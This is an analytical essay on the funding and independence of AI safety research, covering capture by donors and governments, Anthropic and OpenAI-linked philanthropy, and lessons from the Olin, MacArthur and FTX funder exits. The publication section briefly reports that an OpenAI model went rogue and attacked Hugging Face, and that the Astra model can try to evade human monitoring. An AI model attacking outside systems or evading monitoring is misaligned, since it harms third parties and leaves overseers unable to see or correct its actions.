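In AI safety, capture by philanthropists and capture by companies would usually push research in opposite directions. A grantmaker that took up the cause because it fears advanced AI might favor alarming results. A company that sells AI will usually prefer reassuring ones, although a frightening result can also make its product look powerful. One could look for either bias by having three groups test the same model, one paid by foundations, one by the company, and one by neither. If the company's testers rated the model safer than both other groups did, the company's money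 would be the likelier cause. If only the foundations' testers found it dangerous, one would suspect the foundations' money instead.

A government that wants its AI companies to win may pass on their preferences to a safety centre, even if the companies give the centre no money. Critics of the American centre fear that officials will soften its findings in deference to the industry, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación from November 2026.

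### Four questions about autonomy

How free safety researchers are depends on who sets their topics, who controls their access to AI models, who decides what they may publish, and who can dismiss them. Different parties often hold these powers within a single organisation.

In Britain, companies supply part of the Alignment Project's money, but government scientists choose its grants. A company that disliked a project could withhold its next contribution but could not veto the project. In the United States, the centre legally belongs to the Commerce Department, but its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials. Some people think that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, since it gets only $10 million a year. Being closer would also make it easier for the White House to tell the staff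 what to study.

The companies have most of the power over access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but their companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. Access can also be partial. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester needs a record of every step. A company could therefore withhold the most important records and still truthfully say that outsiders had tested its agent.

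The record on publication is more mixed. The American centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems in 2026, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Companies, however, have disclosed some serious failures. In July OpenAI said that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face. This is fairly weak evidence of openness, because the victim was another company and the story would have been hard to suppress. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September, it said that Astra can sometimes try to evade human monitoring. This is better evidence, since OpenAI was describing a fault in a product it was about to sell. In this respect OpenAI was more forthcoming in 2026 than the government body meant to check on it. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't easily tell what it left out.

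Dismissal is the most obvious threat to autonomy, and the clearest recent case comes from government. In April 2026 the American centre appointed a new director, who was fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. Whatever the reasons for the firing, officials who saw this happen may hesitate to publish unwelcome results.

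Employees can also speak out by resigning. A little-known engineer resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned about the dangers of AI, and the Associated Press reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards. A resignation can evidently get attention, but the employee gives up a salary and can do it only once. Philanthropic funding doesn't guarantee that people can speak safely either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements. However, Transformer criticised Coefficient Giving's network at length while getting most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

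By these four tests, a professor with a permanent post probably has the most freedom to choose topics and publish, and the most protection from dismissal, but has no special right to examine an unreleased model. Company researchers have the best access to such models but do worst on the other three tests. The British institute has done fairly well on all four, partly because successive budgets have supported it, but the American experience suggests that a less sympathetic government could change that.

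### Philanthropy from AI fortunes

Philanthropists used to offer safety researchers an alternative to company money. This is becoming less true as more of the donors' wealth comes from the companies themselves.

Donors in effective altruism invested early in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried did so through FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. In 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They still have a charitable interest in Anthropic's success, because the non-profit will have more to give away if the company does well.

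Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. If they gave away 5% of that sum each year and a tenth of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, almost exactly what all its philanthropic funders gave in 2025. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and the shares fell below the listing price within days.

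The company and its staff have made separate commitments:

| Source | Estimated value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | 5% of the company's shares, and more if the price rises enough |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Each employee chooses the charities |
| Company's matching gifts | $53 billion | Three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff |

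These estimates, which UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* attributes to TechCrunch, assume a share price of about $95, compared with $83 at the listing. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the money will probably go to organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety. Formal commitment to the movement looks less common. Dagens PS counts just over 60 current and former employees who have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, while the company has 5,300 staff. The Public Benefit Fund's first promise was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, a subject most people in AI safety don't work on.

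The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business, is already richer. It held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every 4,000 it held, though OpenAI set it up in its present form only in 2025. One of its three main programmes is "AI Resilience", which it describes as practical technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. If the foundation spent 1% of its holdings on AI safety each year, that would be $1.67 billion, nearly as much as all philanthropic funders together expected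 to give in 2026.

These shares give the donors a conflict of interest even if they don't care about personal gain. If a safety researcher found a flaw that cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $16.7 billion, or nine times the field's expected philanthropic income for 2026. A foundation officer who cared only about curing diseases would have a reason to hope nobody looked for the flaw. The officer could reduce the conflict by selling some shares and investing elsewhere, but a foundation that sold too many would lose control of the company it is supposed to oversee.

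Anthropic's founders took the danger seriously before they were rich, so it would be unfair to assume that they now want only comfortable research. But their public language may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's pre-listing filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's mission. A prospectus is written for investors with lawyers' input, so it may be a poor guide to what the founders will fund. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, pointed out that the company announced its fund as the public was turning against AI, when generosity would also have been good for its reputation.

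It is also unclear how much of this money donors will spend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian who once advised GiveWell, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they see both great danger and great promise in what they have built.

### Ideas that serve their backers

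The history of neoliberalism suggests what can happen to ideas when rich people benefit from them. Neoliberals wanted freer trade, less regulation and smaller government. Friedrich Hayek made the moral case in *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944, and an abridged version in *Reader's Digest* reached a far larger audience the next year. In 1947 he founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, where thinkers and donors developed their ideas while the British and American governments were moving in the opposite direction. When the economy faltered in the 1970s, they had an alternative ready. Economists trained at Chicago remade Chile's economy, and then Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan won power. When many people blamed neoliberal policies for the financial crisis of 2008, no rival movement was ready with a replacement.

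Muehlhauser warns that the patient field-building that seems to have worked for neoliberalism may not work for ideas that don't benefit anyone as rich as the business owners who backed it. AI safety's donors may therefore not get the same results if they copy neoliberalism's methods.

AI companies stand to gain from only part of AI safety. The table is a rough judgement of which part.

| Safety work | What an AI company gets from it | Who will probably pay |
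|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | A better product | Companies |
| Defending computer systems | Sales, and less blame for attacks | Companies and governments |
| Testing models before release | Customers' trust, but sometimes a delayed launch | Companies and governments |
| Investigating incidents | Lessons for next time, but bad publicity | Governments |
| Checking companies' claims without their permission | Mostly trouble | Philanthropists |
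| Working out how to slow AI development | Lost sales, unless rivals slow down too | Philanthropists |

If Muehlhauser is right about neoliberalism, the work at the top of the table will grow almost regardless of what philanthropists do, but the work at the bottom will stay small unless someone deliberately funds it. Donors whose money comes from AI shares may be the wrong people to rely on for the work in the last two rows, because those shares would probably lose value if it succeeded.

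The last row is less hopeless than it looks, because a company may want a rule for the whole industry that it would never adopt alone. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $1 billion in sales if its rivals ignored it, but only $200 million if they all had to take it. Suppose also that the company values the lower risk of an accident at $500 million. It would be $500 million worse off if it acted alone, but $300 million better off if a law bound every company. Companies have sometimes acted as if they saw things this way. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American testing centre more money, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company risks little by taking this position while no such law is in prospect, so lobbying for a particular bill that would delay its own next model would be better evidence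 that it wants one.

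## When the main funder leaves

The Rockefeller Foundation left molecular biology when government money was already plentiful. Other funders have closed on purpose, changed their strategy, lost interest or gone bankrupt. A field's fate afterwards depends largely on how much warning its people get and whether anyone else will pay for the work.

### Four kinds of exit

In a planned closure, a foundation spends all its money by a chosen date. After a change of strategy, the foundation still has its money but spends it on other causes. Loss of interest is harder to pin to a particular year, because a programme may shrink for years without an announcement. In a sudden failure, the donor's money disappears.

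| Kind of exit | Example | Notice | Who could replace the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned closure | John M. Olin Foundation, 2005 | At least four years | Law schools and other conservative donors |
| Change of strategy | MacArthur Foundation, nuclear security, 2021 | Three years | One new funder and the few that remained |
| Loss of interest | Dutch government, lab-grown meat, by 2010 | Unclear | Start-ups and laboratories elsewhere |
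| Sudden failure | FTX, 2022 | Almost none | Open Philanthropy and smaller funders |

The categories overlap, and the Dutch case is the least certain, since a government may cut a programme for many reasons.

### The Olin Foundation's planned closure

The industrialist John M. Olin, who died in 1982, decided that his foundation should close within 25 years of his death. He wanted to stop later trustees from departing from his intentions and to achieve more by spending quickly, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*. The foundation began planning its closure after William Simon, the president Olin had chosen, died in 2000 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right*, 2001). The board planned its last meeting for autumn 2005, and National Review (2005) expected a few payments to follow as late as 2008.

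In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the foundation spent about $20 million a year, roughly three times what a permanent foundation of its size would have spent. It could sustain this because its investments often returned 12% to 18% a year. National Review puts its peak assets at $118 million. A 15% return on that is $17.7 million, so spending $20 million in a year would shrink the foundation by only $2.3 million. If shares had done badly that decade, the same spending would have emptied it much sooner.

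Olin made large final gifts to its grantees. Harvard's centre for law and economics got $10 million, which Harvard Law School (2003) called the capstone of an 18-year relationship and the largest foundation grant in the school's history. Stanford got $3 million, more than a third of Olin's $8.2 million total to the school, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. The Chronicle counted $40 million for law and economics over the 15 years to about 2001, while Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics* puts the total at more than $68 million by the time Olin closed. The totals may not cover the same grants, but Olin's early grants were small, so it probably gave much of the difference in its last few years.

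Steven Shavell, who directed the Harvard centre, told The Harvard Crimson that he hoped to make the money last "a good many years" (*Law School Gets $10 Million Gift*). It seems to have lasted, since Harvard Law School still offers students $5,000 fellowships under an Olin grant more than two decades later. If the school invested the whole $10 million and spent 4% a year, it would have $400,000 a year, enough for 80 such fellowships if the centre had no other costs. In addition, most of the field's senior people were law professors, whose posts did not depend on Olin.

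Another Olin programme also outlived the foundation, but with more trouble. From 1997 it paid for conservatives and libertarians to spend a year or two at a law school, writing the articles they needed to become professors. The Federalist Society helped to run it. The programme was later renamed the Olin-Searle fellowships, which suggests that another donor began funding it. Cady (2016), in *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism*, followed the fellows from 1997 to 2011. Many of them became professors, though Cady concedes that people this accomplished would probably have found posts anyway.

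From around 2008, three years after the closure, fewer fellows found posts. Cady first suspected the weak job market for law professors, but concluded that the main reason was that fellows had lost interest in academic careers or left the profession. A fall in a field's numbers soon after its patron leaves can therefore have little to do with the patron.

The fellows in law and economics did very well. Those in public law, which deals with government and the constitution, did only moderately well, although placing them was one of the programme's main goals. Cady, writing for a journal whose readers would mostly agree, blames bias against conservatives. Whatever the reason, the money had led law schools to want law and economics for its own sake, but it had not created comparable demand for conservative constitutional lawyers.

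James Piereson, the foundation's last director, feared that conservatives would quickly lose the ground they had gained unless new donors appeared. Conservatives kept their gains in law, at least. By the first Trump administration, the Federalist Society had over 200 law-school chapters and more than 10,000 members, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Patience of Conservative Philanthropy and Our Federal Court System*. It also had income from other sources and a large supply of lawyers who wanted to be judges.

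### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had worked on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. From 2015 it ran this work as a "Big Bet", its name for a large, time-limited grant programme, and gave $100 million over six years, mostly to research and advocacy groups. The programme's main aim was to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that a 2020 evaluation found the grantees had done a good deal to reduce nuclear danger, but found no route from their work to the foundation's goals for 2025 and 2030. Rather than set an easier goal, MacArthur told grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving the field.

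John Tierney, who ran one of the grantees, said he had not expected MacArthur to leave and, as far as he knew, nor had anyone else in the field. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* nevertheless found grantees grateful for how the foundation left. MacArthur gave them three years' notice and a closing programme of $30 million, about two years of its usual giving. The first $21.3 million went to 28 organisations and included $2.6 million in final grants to groups outside the closing programme, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*.

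*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave the field about $47 million a year, and that MacArthur gave about $15 million (32%) of it. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, was starting a nuclear programme and expected to give around $10 million a year, which would replace all but about $5 million of MacArthur's annual funding.

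Toma warned that the totals were misleading. MacArthur had supported several organisations that had few other large funders, and its grants were unusually long and flexible. If a new donor replaced the whole $15 million but preferred different organisations, the ones MacArthur had supported could still close. Toma had "very high confidence" that the exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. She was also urging donors to step in, so she had a reason to stress the danger.

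The best evidence on what followed is the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which draws on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Of the ten organisations MacArthur most wanted to preserve, nearly half had found some replacement money. Most were anxious but hopeful, a couple thought they or the field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short. The evaluators still considered producing papers and articles the field's main strength.

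This is milder than Toma's forecast but doesn't refute it. The interviews ended as the last grants were running out, and the evaluators did not count how many experts had left. A field could also lose a third of its staff and publish as much as usual the next year, because new research takes so long to appear in print. Kinniment's *Self-sustaining fields literature review* notes that this delay makes it hard to forecast less than two years ahead with methods based on papers.

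MacArthur was winding down its work on criminal justice and climate at about the same time, with similar care. It had supplied about a quarter of American philanthropic money for criminal justice reform between 2014 and 2018. By the time Inside Philanthropy looked into it, MacArthur's talks with other donors had already brought new money to both fields, while nuclear security was struggling the most. A careful exit evidently helps most where other donors are already interested.

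When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, it was the largest foundation still in the field, and few other funders remained. *Research project idea* lists eight foundations, including Ford, Rockefeller and W. Alton Jones, that had apparently stopped or reduced their nuclear funding or were about to. The list may overstate the decline, since the Skoll Foundation, which is on it, told Inside Philanthropy that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. But each exit raises the remaining funders' share of the field's funding. The Hewlett Foundation had already wound down its planned seven-year, $24.7 million programme in 2014, giving its grantees extra help to strengthen their organisations as it did so.

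### Losing interest

MacArthur may also have left the field partly because it lost interest. The evaluation doesn't fully explain the decision, since it criticised one strategy and not the whole field. Emma Belcher, who had led the foundation's nuclear programme for nearly ten years, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker. Later that year the foundation reviewed its strategy, and it ended the programme earlier than it had planned. A programme that depends on one officer's conviction can be at risk when that officer leaves, even if the foundation still has money.

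Lab-grown meat recovered quickly from a similar loss. The Dutch government had been a major funder for many years but had cut its support by 2010, when the field could still have faded away. In 2012, 30 laboratories were reportedly working on it. By the time the Dutch scientist Mark Post served a lab-grown hamburger on television in 2013, the first start-ups had opened. Entrepreneurs could hope to sell a product, but the nuclear groups could not expect investors to take MacArthur's place, because nobody can make much money from a study arguing that nuclear deterrence is mistaken.

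### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until his crypto exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. It collapsed within days of running into trouble, so his grantees had almost no time to prepare. A donor's bankruptcy is also worse for grantees than a closure because creditors may try to recover gifts made before the donor failed (a clawback). A charity may have to return money it has already spent on salaries, and one that has saved part of its grant may be afraid to use it until the claims are settled.

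AI safety as a whole kept growing, and by 2025 more than twice as many people worked in it as in 2022. But some projects that relied on Bankman-Fried's money may have closed or never started, and a count of surviving organisations would not include them.

This growth does not show that the field could survive losing Open Philanthropy. An organisation that had lost its FTX money could still apply to Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in AI safety. If Open Philanthropy had failed instead, the organisation would have had to turn to smaller funds, one of which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

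The timing was also lucky, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month FTX failed, and the resulting attention to AI brought in people and money that the field might not otherwise have found. To separate this effect from that of losing FTX's money, one would need to compare organisations that had relied heavily on FTX with similar ones that had not. If the first group lost many more staff in 2023, the field grew despite the damage. If both grew at the same rate, other donors probably replaced most of the money.

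### Self-sustaining fields

Snodin and Kinniment studied ten academic fields that set out to develop a technology, among them fusion power, RNA vaccines and AI itself. They call a field self-sustaining if it can attract the money and expertise it needs "without reliance on a particular small group of people or funding sources". Their definition has three core parts:

- researchers can expect steady funding from diverse sources;
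- many research groups regularly ask for money to work on the subject;
- the field has a clear identity, with shared goals and basic knowledge and some agreement about the main problems.

Snodin and Kinniment judged that quantum computing had become self-sustaining by 1996. In 1993 a few theorists worked on it with money meant for basic physics. The next year Peter Shor published a method for breaking widely used codes with a quantum computer. By 1996 American government agencies were holding workshops and inviting proposals.

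Eight of the ten fields studied reached that point, after a median of 18 years. The fastest, genetic circuits, took 5 years, and lab-grown meat took 63. The other two, molecular nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage of ageing, had met resistance from mainstream scientists and lacked prototypes.

These findings are rough. The researchers usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field and relied largely on Wikipedia and web searches. The person who judged when a field became self-sustaining also recorded the conditions that might explain it. The researchers also favoured large fields, so 18 years may be a poor guide to small ones. AI safety fits their sample only loosely, because it has no single technology whose completion would count as success.

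AI safety easily meets the second criterion, with roughly 70 technical organisations and many people trying to join them. It partly meets the third, because researchers agree on many of the problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out but still dispute whether catastrophic risks should define the field. It does not yet meet the first for philanthropic money, which was about as concentrated in 2025 as if two funders had each given half. Company and government money makes the sources more diverse, and someone who counts it fully might say that AI safety is already self-sustaining.

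But the criteria concern only whether a field can continue, so a field could be self-sustaining and still be captured by its funders. For example, a field paid for by ten companies that all wanted reassuring results would satisfy the first criterion better than one with a single independent patron.

### A hypothetical exit

Suppose a field's largest funder supplies a share *s* of its budget and leaves. If other funders replace a fraction *r* of the lost money, the share of the old budget that remains is

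1 − *s*(1 − *r*).

The table applies this to MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding and to Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

| Money replaced | Nuclear security (32%) | AI safety, 2026 forecast (54%) | AI safety, 2025 (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 46% | 28% |
| A quarter | 76% | 60% | 46% |
| Half | 84% | 73% | 64% |
| Two-thirds | 89% | 82% | 76% |

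The last row uses the replacement rate that Toma's figures imply for nuclear security. That rate is much harder to reach when the departing funder is larger. To replace a fraction *r* of the giving of a funder that provided a share *s* of the total, the other funders would have to raise their own giving by a fraction *rs*/(1 − *s*). In nuclear security, Longview's expected $10 million equaled 31% of what everyone except MacArthur gave. In AI safety, the other funders would have had to give 171% more in 2025.

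If nobody replaced the money at once and the remaining funders increased their giving by 50% a year, philanthropic funding would take about three years to return to its old level. At 20% a year, it would take seven. Experienced researchers would not wait that long without salaries, and many could get jobs at AI companies. The field might then have to train new supervisors before it could use the restored funding well.

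The field looks less dependent on its main funder when company and government money is included. In 2025, philanthropists gave $566 million, companies spent up to $224 million on safety staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute had a yearly budget of about $89 million, for a total of up to about $879 million. Without Coefficient Giving's $409 million, 53% of this would remain. The field might appear to have survived losing about half its money, but researchers who depend on philanthropy would have lost nearly three-quarters of theirs.

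Other funders would replace more of the lost money for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of a field's philanthropic budget goes to technical work that companies and governments also want, 30% to training newcomers, and 30% to checking companies' claims and studying how to slow AI down. The largest funder, which provides 72% of the money for each, then leaves. Other funders replace 70% of what it gave for technical work, 40% for training, and 10% for checking claims and studying a slowdown.

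| Work | Share of budget before | Money remaining | Share of budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work that others want | 40% | 78% | 53% |
| Training newcomers | 30% | 57% | 29% |
| Checking companies and studying slowdowns | 30% | 35% | 18% |

The field keeps 59% of its budget, but the work that companies have the least reason to fund loses almost two-thirds of its money. Governments might pay for some of that work. A government that wants its own companies to win would probably pay for less of it, much as a government that relies on nuclear weapons is unlikely to fund their critics.

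The Olin example suggests that final gifts could protect some of this work if universities or other lasting institutions were willing to house it. If Coefficient Giving left on MacArthur's terms, with two years' usual giving spread over three, it would spend about $820 million at its 2025 rate. Its recent multi-year grants already give some organisations similar protection. Epoch AI, for example, would have time to look for other donors if Coefficient Giving left tomorrow, but someone living on a one-year grant might not.

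The new AI fortunes could make these replacement rates far too pessimistic. The OpenAI Foundation could cover all of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants to AI safety with about 0.25% of its holdings. But much of this wealth is in AI companies' shares, and so is some of what Moskovitz and Tuna have set aside to give. A crash in the value of AI companies could therefore make several of the field's funders cut their grants in the same year, including those that might have replaced the others.
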